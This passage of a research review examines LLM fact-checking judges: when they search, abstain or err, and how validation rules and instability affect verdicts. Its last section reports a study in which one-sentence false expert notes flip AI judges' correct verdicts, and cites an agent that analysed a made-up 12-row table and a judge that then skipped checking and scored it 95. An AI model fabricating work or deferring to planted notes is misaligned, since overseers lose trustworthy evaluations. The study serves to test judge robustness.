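To curb overconfidence, Xie and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to search at least once, or at least twice, before giving a verdict on Factcheck-Bench. Search costs roughly doubled. F1 on false claims stayed at 0.67 with one required search and fell to 0.64 with two. They concluded that most atomic claims are simple and that further searches can add noise.

The second condition is a weak test of two searches because, judging by the bill, the model ran only about 1.3 per claim. It often disobeyed the instruction, or perhaps counted the snippets from one search as several pieces of evidence.

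The first condition changed the verdicts in the same direction as in the comparison between models. Specificity rose from 74% to 78% and sensitivity fell from 84% to 81%. The judge caught about 6 more false claims and wrongly rejected about 14 more true ones.

Removing the search tool had a larger effect, mainly on FacTool-QA. GPT-4o's F1 on false claims fell by 0.11 on that set but rose slightly on the other two. GPT-4o-mini's F1 fell by 0.10 on FacTool-QA, 0.05 on FELM-WK and 0.07 on BingCheck. GPT-4o-mini had searched for only a minority of the claims, so those few searches had improved its F1 considerably.

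On FacTool-QA, the two models can also be compared with SAFE:

| Design on FacTool-QA | GPT-4o-mini, sensitivity | GPT-4o-mini, specificity | GPT-4o, sensitivity | GPT-4o, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, five searches per claim | 82% | 79% | 88% | 77% |
| FIRE, the model decides | 88% | 59% | 88% | 71% |
| FIRE, no search tool | 84% | 48% | 87% | 54% |

Here the judge that could skip searches accepted many more false claims than SAFE did. With GPT-4o-mini, its specificity was 20 percentage points lower, but the set had only 56 false claims, so the difference is about 11 verdicts.

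Xie and colleagues suggest that FacTool-QA contains rarer facts, while FELM-WK and BingCheck consist mostly of common knowledge. That would explain the results, but they inferred the rarity from the drop in scores and didn't measure it separately. FELM-WK also has poor labels, which could hide a benefit from searching. Still, skipping searches seems to reduce accuracy substantially only when the model doesn't know the subject, and these benchmarks seem to contain too few rare facts to show how large the loss can be. Xie and colleagues ask for test sets with rarer and more complex knowledge.

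### When skipping was worth it

Comparing fees with correct verdicts gives a rough test of the rule that a search should be worth more than it costs. With GPT-4o-mini, FIRE got about 21 more of the 559 test claims right than the same model without search, for an extra 23 cents, or about one cent per additional correct verdict. Switching from FIRE to SAFE cost another $3.02 and produced about 15 fewer correct verdicts, because SAFE gained less on false claims than it lost on true ones.

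Most of the benefit came from the few searches the model chose to make, which is the best argument for letting a judge skip searches. A judge that can identify which claims it is unsure of can get most of the benefit with a small fraction of the searches, and may also avoid some confusing results.

The case against requiring a search is weaker if one kind of error matters more than the other. Suppose, as in the earlier example of medical advice, that accepting a false claim is five times as bad as rejecting a true one. The required search on Factcheck-Bench then prevented 6 × 5 = 30 units of loss and caused 14. By that measure it was worth the additional 41 cents, even though F1 did not improve.

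An analysis of 135 failed claims from the three test sets puts an upper limit on the damage. Xie and colleagues read them and sorted them by cause:

- 44 were faults in the data, such as a "claim" consisting only of the name Elvis Presley, an ambiguous statement or a wrong label;
- 50 involved missing or inaccurate knowledge;
- 26 were reasoning errors, including 8 where the judge was too literal, for example in treating "Word-Cross Puzzle" and "FUN Word-Cross Puzzle" as different games;
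- 15 concerned matters of debate, such as the origin of fortune cookies.

Of these 50 failures, the judge relied on a false memory in 16 and had insufficient or inaccurate external evidence in 30. The other 4 needed expert knowledge. Those 30 include both cases with no external evidence and cases where the search returned poor or wrong pages. Skipped or abandoned searches could therefore explain 16 to 46 failures, or 12% to 34% of the total. Half of the 66 failures on FELM-WK came from faults in the data.

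### Is the judge's confidence a good guide?

FIRE decides whether to search based on the model's stated confidence, so it depends on that confidence being accurate. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, tested this by replacing stated confidence with a combination of two measurements. The first is the difference between the model's probabilities for "true" and "false". For the second, the model explains the claim once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false, and the method measures how strongly the two explanations contradict each other.

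On HoVER, a set of claims that need facts from several articles, GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence had a calibration error of 39 points, and the combined signal reduced it to 21. Wang and colleagues then kept FIRE's search module and changed only the rule for whether to search. Scores rose on all three test sets with both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so FIRE must sometimes have chosen the wrong claims to search on.

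The full system, which also writes better-targeted queries, helped a weak model most. On FELM-WK, it raised GPT-3.5-turbo's F1 on false claims from 0.23 to 0.66, but GPT-4.1's only from 0.65 to 0.68. GPT-4.1 may have gained less because its confidence was already a better guide, or because FELM-WK's bad labels leave little room for improvement.

Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) take a similar precaution in *FASTFACT*. The model labels each claim as it extracts it, using six labels that include "Likely Supported" and "Unsure". The system skips the search only if the label is definite and the claim passes a confidence threshold. For the other claims, it downloads web pages that average about 7,000 words, compared with about 24 for a search snippet.

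On 400 long answers, human annotators agreed with 92.9% of FaStFact's verdicts, counting only disagreements that affect the score. FaStFact's average score was also close to the human average (0.780 against 0.792), but partly because its errors cancelled out. It scored biographies too high (0.677 against 0.522) and a set of essays and open-ended questions too low (0.774 against 0.889). One would expect a model's memory to be unreliable on biographies of obscure people, but these figures combine skipped and searched claims, so they don't establish that skipping caused the inflated biography score.

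### One search against five

The fact-checker BAFE also does better with fewer searches. It compares each claim with a Wikipedia page and searches Google only for claims the page doesn't support, with one query each. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* reports that, on 786 facts from biographies, BAFE agreed with the majority of three human annotators 89.3% of the time, compared with 84.5% for SAFE, which uses five queries per claim. BAFE cost 7 cents per answer, and SAFE cost 49 cents.

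One of SAFE's mistakes shows how extra searches can hurt. SAFE rejected the true claim that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. Its searches kept returning the same snippet, which mentioned "75 wins & 50 nominations" next to the words "Academy Awards", and the judge concluded that the film had 50 Academy Award nominations. BAFE's single query returned a wider range of results, including one that gave the correct number.

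The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of searches. BAFE also uses Wikipedia, takes more results per query and removes misleading text from the snippets. It is also more likely to accept claims, because a claim needs to pass only one of its two checks. The comparison is good evidence that five poor searches can be worse than one decent source, but it provides little evidence about whether a judge should stop after one search.

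### When search results lower the score

In *CaseFacts*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) tested GPT-4o on 500 claims about US Supreme Court rulings. The claims were written in everyday language, without names or dates. The model had to label each one supported, refuted or overruled, and cite the relevant cases from a list in the prompt. Allowing it to search the web lowered its accuracy from 60.0% to 57.4%. The score for citing the right cases fell from 0.232 to 0.212, partly because the searches brought up cases that were not on the list.

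This is weak evidence against searching. The difference in accuracy is 13 claims, which could be chance, and 280 of the 500 claims were "supported", so a judge that always gave that answer would have scored 56%. GPT-4o could barely do the task with or without the web. For legal claims, a general search engine may mostly find pages that are related but don't settle the claim.

In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had GPT-4o write false news stories, extracted 697 claims by hand, and asked GPT-4o to judge them with and without search results. A program ran the search, so the model could not skip it, but the model could decline to give a verdict.

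Search results cut the share of claims the model left undecided from 45% to 16%, but raised the share of wrong verdicts from 4.7% to 13%. Among the claims the model decided, the error rate rose from about 9% to 16%. Search results raised the share of correct labels from 38% to 70% for false claims but lowered it from 87% to 67% for true ones. Of the 92 wrong verdicts, Yao and colleagues attribute 55 to irrelevant results, 27 to bad reasoning and 10 to searches that returned nothing.

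The study's closest examples of premature verdicts came from these empty searches. The search found nothing for 114 claims, but GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them and was right on 64. However, 76% of all the claims in the study were false, so a judge that takes "no results" to mean "false" will usually be right. On a set of mostly true but obscure claims, the same approach would produce mostly wrong verdicts. Yao and colleagues suspect that the prompt encouraged GPT-4o to give these verdicts, because the list it introduced as related snippets was empty.

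### When the answer is already online

Searching helped most in a study of claims whose verdicts had already been published. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site that rates statements on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Without search, the standard models averaged an F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3 over the six ratings. GPT-4o's search version scored 0.50 higher than its ordinary version, and GPT-4o-mini's scored 0.35 higher.

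Much of this gain probably came from finding PolitiFact's own verdict. The search version of GPT-4o linked to the original PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. An earlier study, *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (Quelle and Bovet, 2023), removed PolitiFact's pages from the search results. DeVerna and colleagues report that search still improved true-or-false verdicts there, but that results on the six-point scale remained low and erratic.

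Google's models did worse with search than without it. Gemini 2.0 Flash linked to a page in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in none. The missing links could mean that the models skipped the search, or that they searched and didn't cite the results. Even GPT-4o gave no link in 36% of its answers. When DeVerna and colleagues put summaries of PolitiFact articles directly into the prompt, the two Gemini models' scores rose by at least 0.60, so the models could use good evidence once they had it.

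Pavlíček and colleagues cite two other results that fit the view that the benefit of searching depends on the claims. In one study, a search agent's accuracy levelled off after about three searches. In another, web search improved verdicts on political claims but not on claims derived from Wikipedia.

### A test on specialist facts

The strongest test of skipping would use facts that models are unlikely to remember. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes close, with 718 claims from five databases maintained by experts. One claim is that the protein CSK directly activates the protein SRC, and another is that a particular object is a planet orbiting a particular star. The paper tests several designs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer model than any in the original FIRE experiments, and allows it to answer "uncertain".

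The table compares no search with two designs in which the model decides when to stop searching. One is FIRE, adapted to search scientific papers. The other is ReAct, a general method in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Both had the same search tools and a limit of 20 steps. The model abstained on the remaining claims in each cell.

| Subject (database) | No search: right / wrong | FIRE: right / wrong | ReAct: right / wrong |
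|---|---|---|---|
| Protein interactions (SIGNOR) | 63% / 11% | 75% / 19% | 78% / 12% |
| Cell signalling (ConnectomeDB) | 53% / 22% | 50% / 36% | 70% / 22% |
| Gene regulation (ExTRI) | 21% / 13% | 73% / 18% | 74% / 10% |
| Nuclear physics (NUBASE) | 5% / 0% | 8% / 80% | 18% / 11% |
| Exoplanets (NASA) | 7% / 4% | 70% / 23% | 55% / 6% |

For the last three subjects, Ai and colleagues had removed claims that a model could answer correctly from memory, which partly explains the low scores without search. The first two subjects give a fairer comparison, and on those ReAct's searches added 15 to 17 points. That is far more than GPT-4o gained from searching on FELM-WK or BingCheck, as one would expect if rare facts make searching worthwhile.

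Without search, Sonnet 4.6 mostly abstained when it didn't know. In nuclear physics it declined to judge 95% of the claims and got almost none wrong. With FIRE, it got 80% wrong. Of the 85 nuclear claims, 77 were true, so a judge that rejected everything would have been right 9% of the time. FIRE was right 8% of the time. It looks very much as if the judge searched, failed to find support and concluded that the claims were false. Ai and colleagues describe this as a characteristic failure, in which judges reject more claims when a shallow search finds no support. GPT-4o, a less capable model, seems to have made the same mistake with the empty search results in the study of news reports.

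ReAct used the same model and tools and was wrong on only 11% of the nuclear claims, because it usually abstained. So FIRE's errors come more from how its design leads the model to treat an inconclusive search than from letting the model choose when to stop.

Ai and colleagues found further support for this when they compared several stopping rules on 200 of the claims, using their own system, which keeps a structured record of the facts it has found. When the prompt told the agent to use all four rounds of evidence gathering, 65% of its verdicts were right, and it used 3.1 rounds on average. When Sonnet 4.6 rated whether the evidence was sufficient, and the agent could stop once the rating was high enough, accuracy rose to 76% with an average of 2.3 rounds. With the weaker Qwen3.5-9B as the rater, accuracy was only 68%. The agent did not follow the rule strictly in either case, since it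 could still stop early when told to use every round. Still, letting a capable model judge whether well-organised evidence was sufficient produced more accurate verdicts than telling the agent to search more.

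## Experiments that follow the evidence from retrieval to verdict

FIRE and similar experiments count searches and score verdicts. When a verdict is wrong, those numbers don't show whether the judge lacked the decisive passage or had it and didn't use it. To separate the two cases, Pavlíček and colleagues at the University of Ostrava saved every evidence packet and reply from the judge, then traced which stage the evidence had reached before each error.

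The experiments used 293 claims from three public datasets. FEVER (100 claims) consists of statements derived from Wikipedia, FEVER 2.0 (93) adds statements written to trip up fact-checking systems, and AVeriTeC (100) contains real-world claims with evidence from the web. Human annotators had labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and recorded the evidence behind their decisions. AVeriTeC has a fourth label for conflicting evidence. Two thirds of the AVeriTeC claims used are refuted, so a judge that always answered "refuted" would score 66% on them.

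The system checked every claim under two conditions. In the first, it searched small stores that held only evidence the annotators had used: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and between one and ten question-and-answer pairs for each AVeriTeC claim. Almost any search succeeds in a store that small, so the remaining errors must arise after retrieval. In the second, it searched 20.8 million Wikipedia passages or, for AVeriTeC, large collections of archived web pages. In the main runs, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters did both the searching and the judging.

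Pavlíček and colleagues used all 293 claims while developing the system, so the scores may not carry over to new claims. They call their negative findings on search control and validation exploratory.

### Five search controllers and four validation rules

A search controller decides what to look for and when to stop. The study compared five:

- the single pass searches once, with the claim as the query;
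- the adaptive gate, described earlier, searches again if the model reports a missing fact;
- the question ledger starts with up to three questions written by the model, searches for each, and allows one follow-up search for each question still open;
- the dependency controller puts the questions in order and inserts each answer into the next query, so for the Acme claim it must find Mira's name in a source before it asks where she was born;
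- the tool agent chooses its own actions, with at most twelve model calls and six searches.

All five end with a judge that reads the claim and the packet. The judge's reply contains a verdict, a stance and a confidence for each passage, the passages it cites, the share of the claim that the evidence covers, and a written justification. A program then applies four rules:

1. **Stance alignment.** A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage to which the judge gave the same stance, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
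2. **Coverage.** A verdict of "supported" needs the judge to report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
3. **Conflict declaration.** If the judge assessed passages in opposite directions, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict needs passages on both sides.
4. **Attribution review.** If the claim contains a reporting expression such as "said", "declared" or "according to", and the verdict is "supported" or "refuted", a second model call checks whether the cited passages establish who spoke, what they said and when. It can withhold the verdict.

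Any verdict that fails a rule becomes "not enough information". The rules can therefore cancel a wrong verdict but never correct it to the opposite one.

### One search was enough in the small stores

Of the 293 claims, 228 had annotated evidence. A single hybrid search, which matches both words and meaning, put the complete evidence in the packet for 226 of them. The other controllers could therefore do so for at most two more, and the table shows their costs.

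| Controller (hybrid search, except the agent) | Model calls per claim | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 1.0–1.1 | 81% | 74% | 65% |
| Adaptive gate | 2.1–2.5 | 81% | 69% | 65% |
| Question ledger | 4.4–4.6 | 81% | 70% | 64% |
| Tool agent | 4.3–7.2 | 80% | 67% | 65% |
| Dependency controller | 7.9–9.8 | 67% | 52% | 45% |

Only the dependency controller's deficit is clearly larger than chance would explain. Part of it comes from the scoring, which counted a task as wrong whenever the model broke the required format in an intermediate step, even if the judge still gave a verdict. For the others, samples of about 100 claims can reveal only net differences of roughly 8 to 12 claims or more, so the study rules out a large gain from extra searching here but not a small one.

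Some of the agent's behaviour could be called lazy. On the two Wikipedia datasets, 99 of its 193 investigations ended because it repeated an action. On AVeriTeC, it declared all 100 investigations finished, although 31 still listed an open question. Its packets contained all the annotated answers for 78 AVeriTeC claims, compared with 99 for the single pass, yet both scored 65% on that dataset. Some of the missing answers were probably unnecessary for the verdict, and a count of unfinished investigations would not show this.

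### Different verdicts on identical requests

In the small stores, verdicts under the gate and the ledger differed from those under the single pass in whether they were right 22 times. In 21 of those cases, the judge had received exactly the same request as under the single pass, so the searching could not have caused the difference.

A second run of the single pass confirmed that the judge itself was unstable. All 293 requests were identical to those in the first run, the temperature was zero (which turns off deliberate randomness) and the seed was fixed, but 20 verdicts changed. Seven went from right to wrong, four from wrong to right, and nine from one wrong verdict to another. In the full collections, a repeat run changed 32 verdicts. However, two consecutive runs on another 714 claims gave identical replies.

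According to its logs, the server saved time by reusing stored calculations from earlier requests, which can slightly alter the numbers inside the model. This may explain the differences between repeated runs. Pavlíček and colleagues did not test this explanation, but *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested it on other models. With reuse turned off, repeated runs matched exactly. For one 7-billion-parameter model, reusing calculations changed the course of 37% of multi-step tasks when the weights were stored at 16 bits, and 83% at four bits, the precision used in Ostrava. In a separate test on mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net effect on accuracy.

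The Ostrava rate of 20 in 293, or 6.8%, is not unusual. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found that judges comparing chatbot answers changed between 0.13% and 9.7% of their verdicts in repeated runs, depending on the judge. A single trace in which a judge abstains despite good evidence is therefore only a weak sign that it does so regularly, since the same request might get a verdict next time.

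### Thirty-three abstentions with the evidence in the packet

In the small stores, the single pass was wrong on 62 claims with annotated evidence, and the packet contained the complete evidence for 56 of them. The most common error, with 34 cases, was an abstention on a claim that the annotators considered decidable. The packet contained the complete evidence for 33 of these. Of those 33, the judge itself abstained on 15, and the validation rules replaced its verdict with an abstention on the other 18. Sixteen of the replaced verdicts were "supported" or "refuted", and two were "conflicting evidence".

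The Labor Day claim described earlier is one of the 18. The judge had marked the annotated sentence as refuting the claim but gave the verdict "supported", which the stance-alignment rule changed to "not enough information".

The rule stopped the system from returning "supported" for a false claim, but it also discarded the right answer, which the rest of the reply contained. The same thing happened with four other claims, all refuted but marked "supported". Taking the verdict from the judge's assessment of the passages would have given the right label in all five cases, and the judge needed no further search.

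The cause of these slips is uncertain. Two of the five claims contain a negation, which may have confused the judge. The judge also appears to write its verdict before its justification, so it may give a verdict before it has worked out the answer. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tested both orders on AVeriTeC with three small models and found that accuracy changed by less than three points. That is a reason not to blame the order alone, but the order could still contribute, because a fault affecting 5 of 293 claims would change accuracy by at most 1.7 points.

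The remaining 13 overturned verdicts show other faults in the rules. In two cases, two passages together proved the claim, but the judge marked each as partial support, so neither satisfied the stance rule. The attribution review withheld eight verdicts on these decidable claims, seven of them correct. The review examined one claim, about the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County, because it contained the word "declared", and another because the program mistook the noun "states" in "35% of revenue goes to states" for a verb of reporting. In all, the judge had entered the right verdict in 10 of the 18 cases before a rule removed it.

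Across all 293 claims, the rules removed ten correct verdicts and turned five wrong ones into correct abstentions. The loss was on AVeriTeC, where correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65. These results don't justify dropping such rules, because a verdict that nobody can trace to a passage is of little use to a reader. But the rules cause errors of their own, and these count against the judge in an accuracy score.

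Most of the judge's own 15 abstentions seem to reflect a strict standard of proof. Given a description of *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction, it would not conclude that the film is not horror. In four AVeriTeC cases, the claim came from a satirical or fabricated-news site, and the judge did not accept that as a refutation. In another case, it failed to calculate a percentage from two numbers in the evidence, which is closer to what people mean by laziness. These descriptions are tentative because Claude proposed the categories and no human annotators validated them, but the split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved replies.

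### Ten judges with identical packets

A 9-billion-parameter model might abstain too readily or make avoidable errors, so Pavlíček and colleagues gave the same 293 packets to ten judges from eight model families. The table shows how often each judge abstained on the 215 claims labelled "supported" or "refuted", and how many correct verdicts the rules gained or lost.

| Judge | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Abstentions on 215 decidable claims | Of these, caused by the rules | Net effect of the rules |
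|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 80% | 74% | 72% | 17 | 10 | +4 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 83% | 78% | 68% | 37 | 10 | −4 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 84% | 74% | 66% | 28 | 8 | −3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80% | 80% | 60% | 50 | 7 | −6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 80% | 62% | 64% | 44 | 9 | −7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 72% | 60% | 53% | 82 | 3 | 0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 80% | 65% | 56% | 60 | 5 | +3 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 85% | 78% | 60% | 43 | 4 | −2 |
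| Muse Glimmer 30B | 81% | 72% | 54% | 75 | 21 | −15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 82% | 73% | 48% | 40 | 8 | −5 |

The 9B model abstained least. Both larger Qwen models abstained more often, so abstentions did not fall steadily with size. The judges tended to abstain on the same claims. At least seven of the ten abstained on each of 26 claims, and none abstained on 76. Difficult claims or ambiguous evidence would explain that pattern well, but a judge's general tendency to skip work would not.

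The Labor Day error also occurred elsewhere. In 27 replies from eight judges, the verdict contradicted every passage that the judge had assessed with confidence, and in 19 of these the passages pointed to the right label. The effect of the rules varied widely between judges because each fills in the fields differently. Muse Glimmer lost 15 correct verdicts overall. Most of the interventions came from the coverage rule, because Muse Glimmer often reported too little coverage alongside a verdict of "supported".

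This comparison used an earlier prompt and no attribution review, so its figures can't be compared with those from the main runs. No one checked whether each packet contained the complete evidence, so some of the abstentions may have been correct responses to an incomplete packet.

### What changed in the full collections

When the system searched the full collections, the single pass's accuracy fell by 19 points to 62% on FEVER, by 17 points to 57% on FEVER 2.0, and by 29 points to 36% on AVeriTeC. The drop had different causes on Wikipedia and on the web.

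The number of correct verdicts on the 128 Wikipedia claims with annotated evidence was 101 in both conditions. The loss came from the 65 claims labelled "not enough information", on which correct answers fell from 49 to 14. The small stores had contained nothing about the subject of 39 of these claims, which makes abstaining easy. The full Wikipedia contained related pages, and the judge marked 48 of the 65 claims "supported" or "refuted".

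These extra verdicts are the most likely in the study to be premature, but Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the pages the judge read justified them, so some may have been sound. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, 2024) found that the larger models of the time also often gave wrong answers when the retrieved text was insufficient, while smaller models often erred or abstained even when it was sufficient. The Ostrava judge seems to have both problems.

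On AVeriTeC, retrieval was much worse. Only 39 of the 99 claims with cited pages had all of those pages in their collection, and the single pass put every cited page in the packet for only six claims. Missing pages cannot explain the whole drop in accuracy, because accuracy also halved on the 39 claims whose pages were all available, from 26 correct to 13. The evidence also changed in form, since the small stores held the annotators' answers, some of which state the fact-checker's conclusion, while the full collections held ordinary page text.

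In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in the other direction when they replaced retrieved evidence with annotated evidence. The accuracy of two Llama models rose by 14 and 16 points on AVeriTeC, and by up to 22 points on other datasets. The researchers also tested an agent modelled on FIRE. On AVeriTeC, it did better than a single search but far worse than the models given annotated evidence.

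None of the Ostrava controllers recovered the loss. In the first run, the gate and the ledger scored within three points of the single pass. When the researchers repeated the comparison with one loaded copy of the model, to reduce the instability described above, the gate corrected seven verdicts and made one wrong. That gain could still be due to chance, and the gate needed more than twice as many model calls.

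The tool agent made more calls on the harder task, eight to eleven per claim. It scored four points above the single pass on FEVER, five below on FEVER 2.0 and six above on AVeriTeC, but all three differences could be due to chance. On 714 Wikipedia claims new to the study, it scored 54.2%, compared with 55.7% for the single pass, while making nearly nine times as many calls. Part of the problem was how it selected evidence. On the original claims, it found the complete evidence for 107 but passed it to the judge for only 89, whereas the single pass delivered it for 115.

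The Ostrava team ran the controllers only with a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, and a stronger model might control the search better. The stopping rule that Ai and colleagues tested worked better with Claude Sonnet 4.6 than with Qwen 3.5 9B.

### An early stop and an unused passage need different repairs

The table shows how many errors the single pass made on claims with annotated evidence, and the fix that seems appropriate for each. For AVeriTeC in the full collections, "evidence" means the cited pages, and finding those is a weaker test than finding the decisive sentence.

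| What happened to the annotated evidence | Errors, small stores | Errors, full collections | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The store did not contain it | 0 | 37 | Search another source |
| The search did not return it | 0 | 28 | Better queries, or more of them |
| The search returned it but the packet omitted it | 2 | 3 | Better selection of passages |
| The packet contained it and the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 | A different judge or prompt, or better rules |
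| The judge returned no valid reply | 4 | 2 | A more reliable reply format |

A judge that stops too early causes errors of the second kind, and one that ignores a passage causes errors of the fourth. Both can produce the label "not enough information". A developer who saw only that label might conclude that the judge had searched too little and require more searches. More searches could have helped with almost none of the 62 errors in the small stores, which fits FIRE's finding that a forced search did not raise its score. They could also do harm, because the program reselects the packet after each search, and a new passage can push out one that the judge needed.

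In the full collections, more searching might have helped with the 28 errors where the search missed existing evidence. It might also have found other evidence for some of the 37 claims with missing pages. But the program was designed to stop after one query, so even the 28 errors don't show that the model would have chosen to stop.

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* supports the same distinction with larger models and harder questions. Two open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, had almost the same accuracy (69.2% and 68.6%). Most of Kimi's errors came after it had found at least some of the decisive evidence, while most of DeepSeek's came when it had found none. Across the six agents, wrong runs were about two to three times as long as correct ones, mostly because the agents kept searching without finding anything new. A rule that flagged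 short runs as careless would therefore have missed most of these failures.

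## Experiments with misleading notes, planted faults and conflicting evidence

The Ostrava study found that some judges gave the wrong verdict even when they had the decisive passage. Other researchers have deliberately provoked such errors. They make one change to what the judge reads and compare its verdicts with and without it.

### A note that contradicts the judge

Brown and colleagues tested whether a judge that can check the facts still defers to an expert who is wrong. They used about 980 records of AI agents at work, from five test sets. In 156 of them, an agent had used the web to answer a research question, and the judge could search and open pages to check the answer. The rest concerned files, databases, command-line tasks and software repairs, where the judge could inspect the results directly.

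Every judge first assessed each record three times, and the majority verdict was taken as its answer. It then assessed the record three more times with a one-sentence note added to its instructions. The note described a fictitious domain expert who had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion to the judge's majority verdict. It gave no reasons for this conclusion, which was correct only when the judge had been wrong.

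The main measure is

harmful flip rate = correct verdicts that the note turned wrong / all verdicts that were correct without the note.

The helpful flip rate is the corresponding share of wrong verdicts that the note turned right.

| Judge | Harmful flips, all records | Harmful flips, web research | Helpful flips, web research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 36% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 27% | 74% |
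| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 14% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 6% | 21% |

The paper's headline figure of 40% is Opus's average over the five test sets. (The paper sometimes calls the model Opus 4.6, but its methods section, results tables and reference list give 4.7.) Rates for individual combinations of judge and test set ranged from 3% to 77%. More than half of the records were software repairs that Sonnet 4.6 had made, and as a judge it almost never changed its verdict on those, perhaps because of a bias toward its own work. Without them, Sonnet's harmful flip rate was 20%.

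Opus was the most accurate of the four judges without the note, at 76%. Its accuracy fell to 47%, the lowest of the four, when the note was false, and was 62% across true and false notes combined. Sonnet's combined accuracy stayed at 75% because its 78 harmful verdict changes and 81 helpful ones nearly cancelled out.

Some verdicts would have changed even without a note. Ayyagari found that some judges change nearly 10% of their verdicts when they repeat a task, and Brown and colleagues do not report how many majority verdicts would change in a second round without a note. This matters most for their weakest note, a remark from someone who had "only skimmed this quickly". It overturned 8% of correct verdicts, which instability alone might explain. The confident note overturned 26% in the same comparison, a difference too large for instability to explain.

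The wording of the note also mattered. In a separate test, Sonnet marked which of seven to nine kinds of error a failed record contained. When a note said that the errors were present, Sonnet marked 46% to 65% of the categories it had previously left blank. It marked only 22% to 24% when the note just asked it to check for them. Notes from a supposed expert had about twice the effect of notes from another language model.

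Notes claiming failure did more damage than notes claiming success in four of the five test sets. On web research, notes claiming failure overturned 53% of correct acceptances, while notes claiming success overturned 14% of correct rejections. A fact-checker with the same weakness would lose more sensitivity (accepting true claims) than specificity (rejecting false ones).

### Most harmful flips followed an adequate investigation

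To find out how the judges went wrong, three language models compared each trace that ended in a harmful flip with the same judge's trace without the note. They assigned the flip to one of three types:

- over-trust, where the judge investigated about as well as before, reached the right conclusion and then reversed its verdict to match the note;
- invented support, where the judge made up a fact or a requirement to justify the new verdict;
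- under-investigation, where the judge stopped early after a worse search than before.

One example of over-trust involves five East Asian instruments in the Metropolitan Museum in New York. An agent called one of them a huqin. The museum calls it an erhu, a member of the huqin family. The judge looked up the same museum records and Wikipedia article with and without the note. It accepted the answer without the note but called the identification "factually incorrect" with it. The case was already close, since one of the three verdicts without the note had also gone against the agent.

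The traces from one case show a judge checking less when given a misleading note. An agent had to analyse a database of 300,024 employees but made up a table of 12 people and analysed that instead. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables and, after 30 tool calls, scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. When a note stated that the work was complete, the judge stopped after 11 calls, never queried the real tables and gave a score of 95.

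Over-trust accounted for 75% of Opus's harmful flips and 67% of Sonnet's. Under-investigation accounted for 11% of these two judges' combined flips. The two open-weight judges' flips were spread more evenly over the three types. Under-investigation made up 23% of the flips by all four judges, so its share must have been above 23% for the open-weight pair.

The models that assigned these types also made mistakes. Three people independently classified 97 harmful flips in pass-or-fail verdicts, and by majority they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation (stopping early) and 9% to invented support. The models agreed with them on 74% of the cases but found invented support almost three times as often.

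### Did more investigation protect the judges?

Brown and colleagues tested whether low effort explained the harmful flips. Using about 2,000 verdicts per judge, they correlated the number of turns a judge took (messages from the judge, each of which may contain several tool calls) with whether its verdict flipped. The correlation was positive for the Claude judges, at +0.21 for Opus and +0.23 for Sonnet, so their longer investigations ended in a flip more often. It was negative for the open-weight judges, at −0.12 for Qwen and −0.27 for GPT-OSS. All four correlations are weak, with the number of turns accounting for 1% to 7% of the variation in whether a verdict flipped.

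They also don't establish that extra turns caused or prevented flips, because the judges chose how many turns to take. The difficulty of a record could affect both turns and flips, and a judge whose findings contradict the note may keep looking because of the contradiction. Sonnet rarely flipped on software repairs and often on web research, so combining the test sets could also produce a correlation if web research took more turns. A better test would randomly assign the turn limit, for example five or twenty turns on the same record.

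The turn counts seem more informative than the correlations. Sonnet took more than three turns for 99% of these verdicts and Opus for 90%, so few of their flips can have come from judges that did very little checking. GPT-OSS finished within three turns 29% of the time and Qwen 16%. Both flipped more often when they took fewer turns, so low effort could well be part of the explanation for those two.

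A contradicting note sometimes made a judge investigate better. In one web-research record, an agent had claimed that a list of favourite films by the director Ari Aster included *Fanny and Alexander*. The website blocked automated visitors, so the judge, Sonnet, could not open the list directly. Without the note, Sonnet made 40 tool calls but still accepted the claim prematurely, without seeing the list, partly because the unverified films were "well-known Criterion titles" (Criterion publishes classic films and hosts the list). With a note that the work was incomplete, Sonnet tried an archived copy of the page, found the list and saw that the film was not on it.

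About 33% of the helpful flips came from better investigation of this kind, and 23% of the harmful flips came from worse investigation. Brown and colleagues conclude that the note's net effect is slightly more investigation. But the main experiment had 477 helpful flips and 730 harmful ones, so at those percentages better and worse investigation would account for about the same number of flips.

### Four repairs and their cost

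Brown and colleagues tried four ways to protect Sonnet 4.6 from the note:

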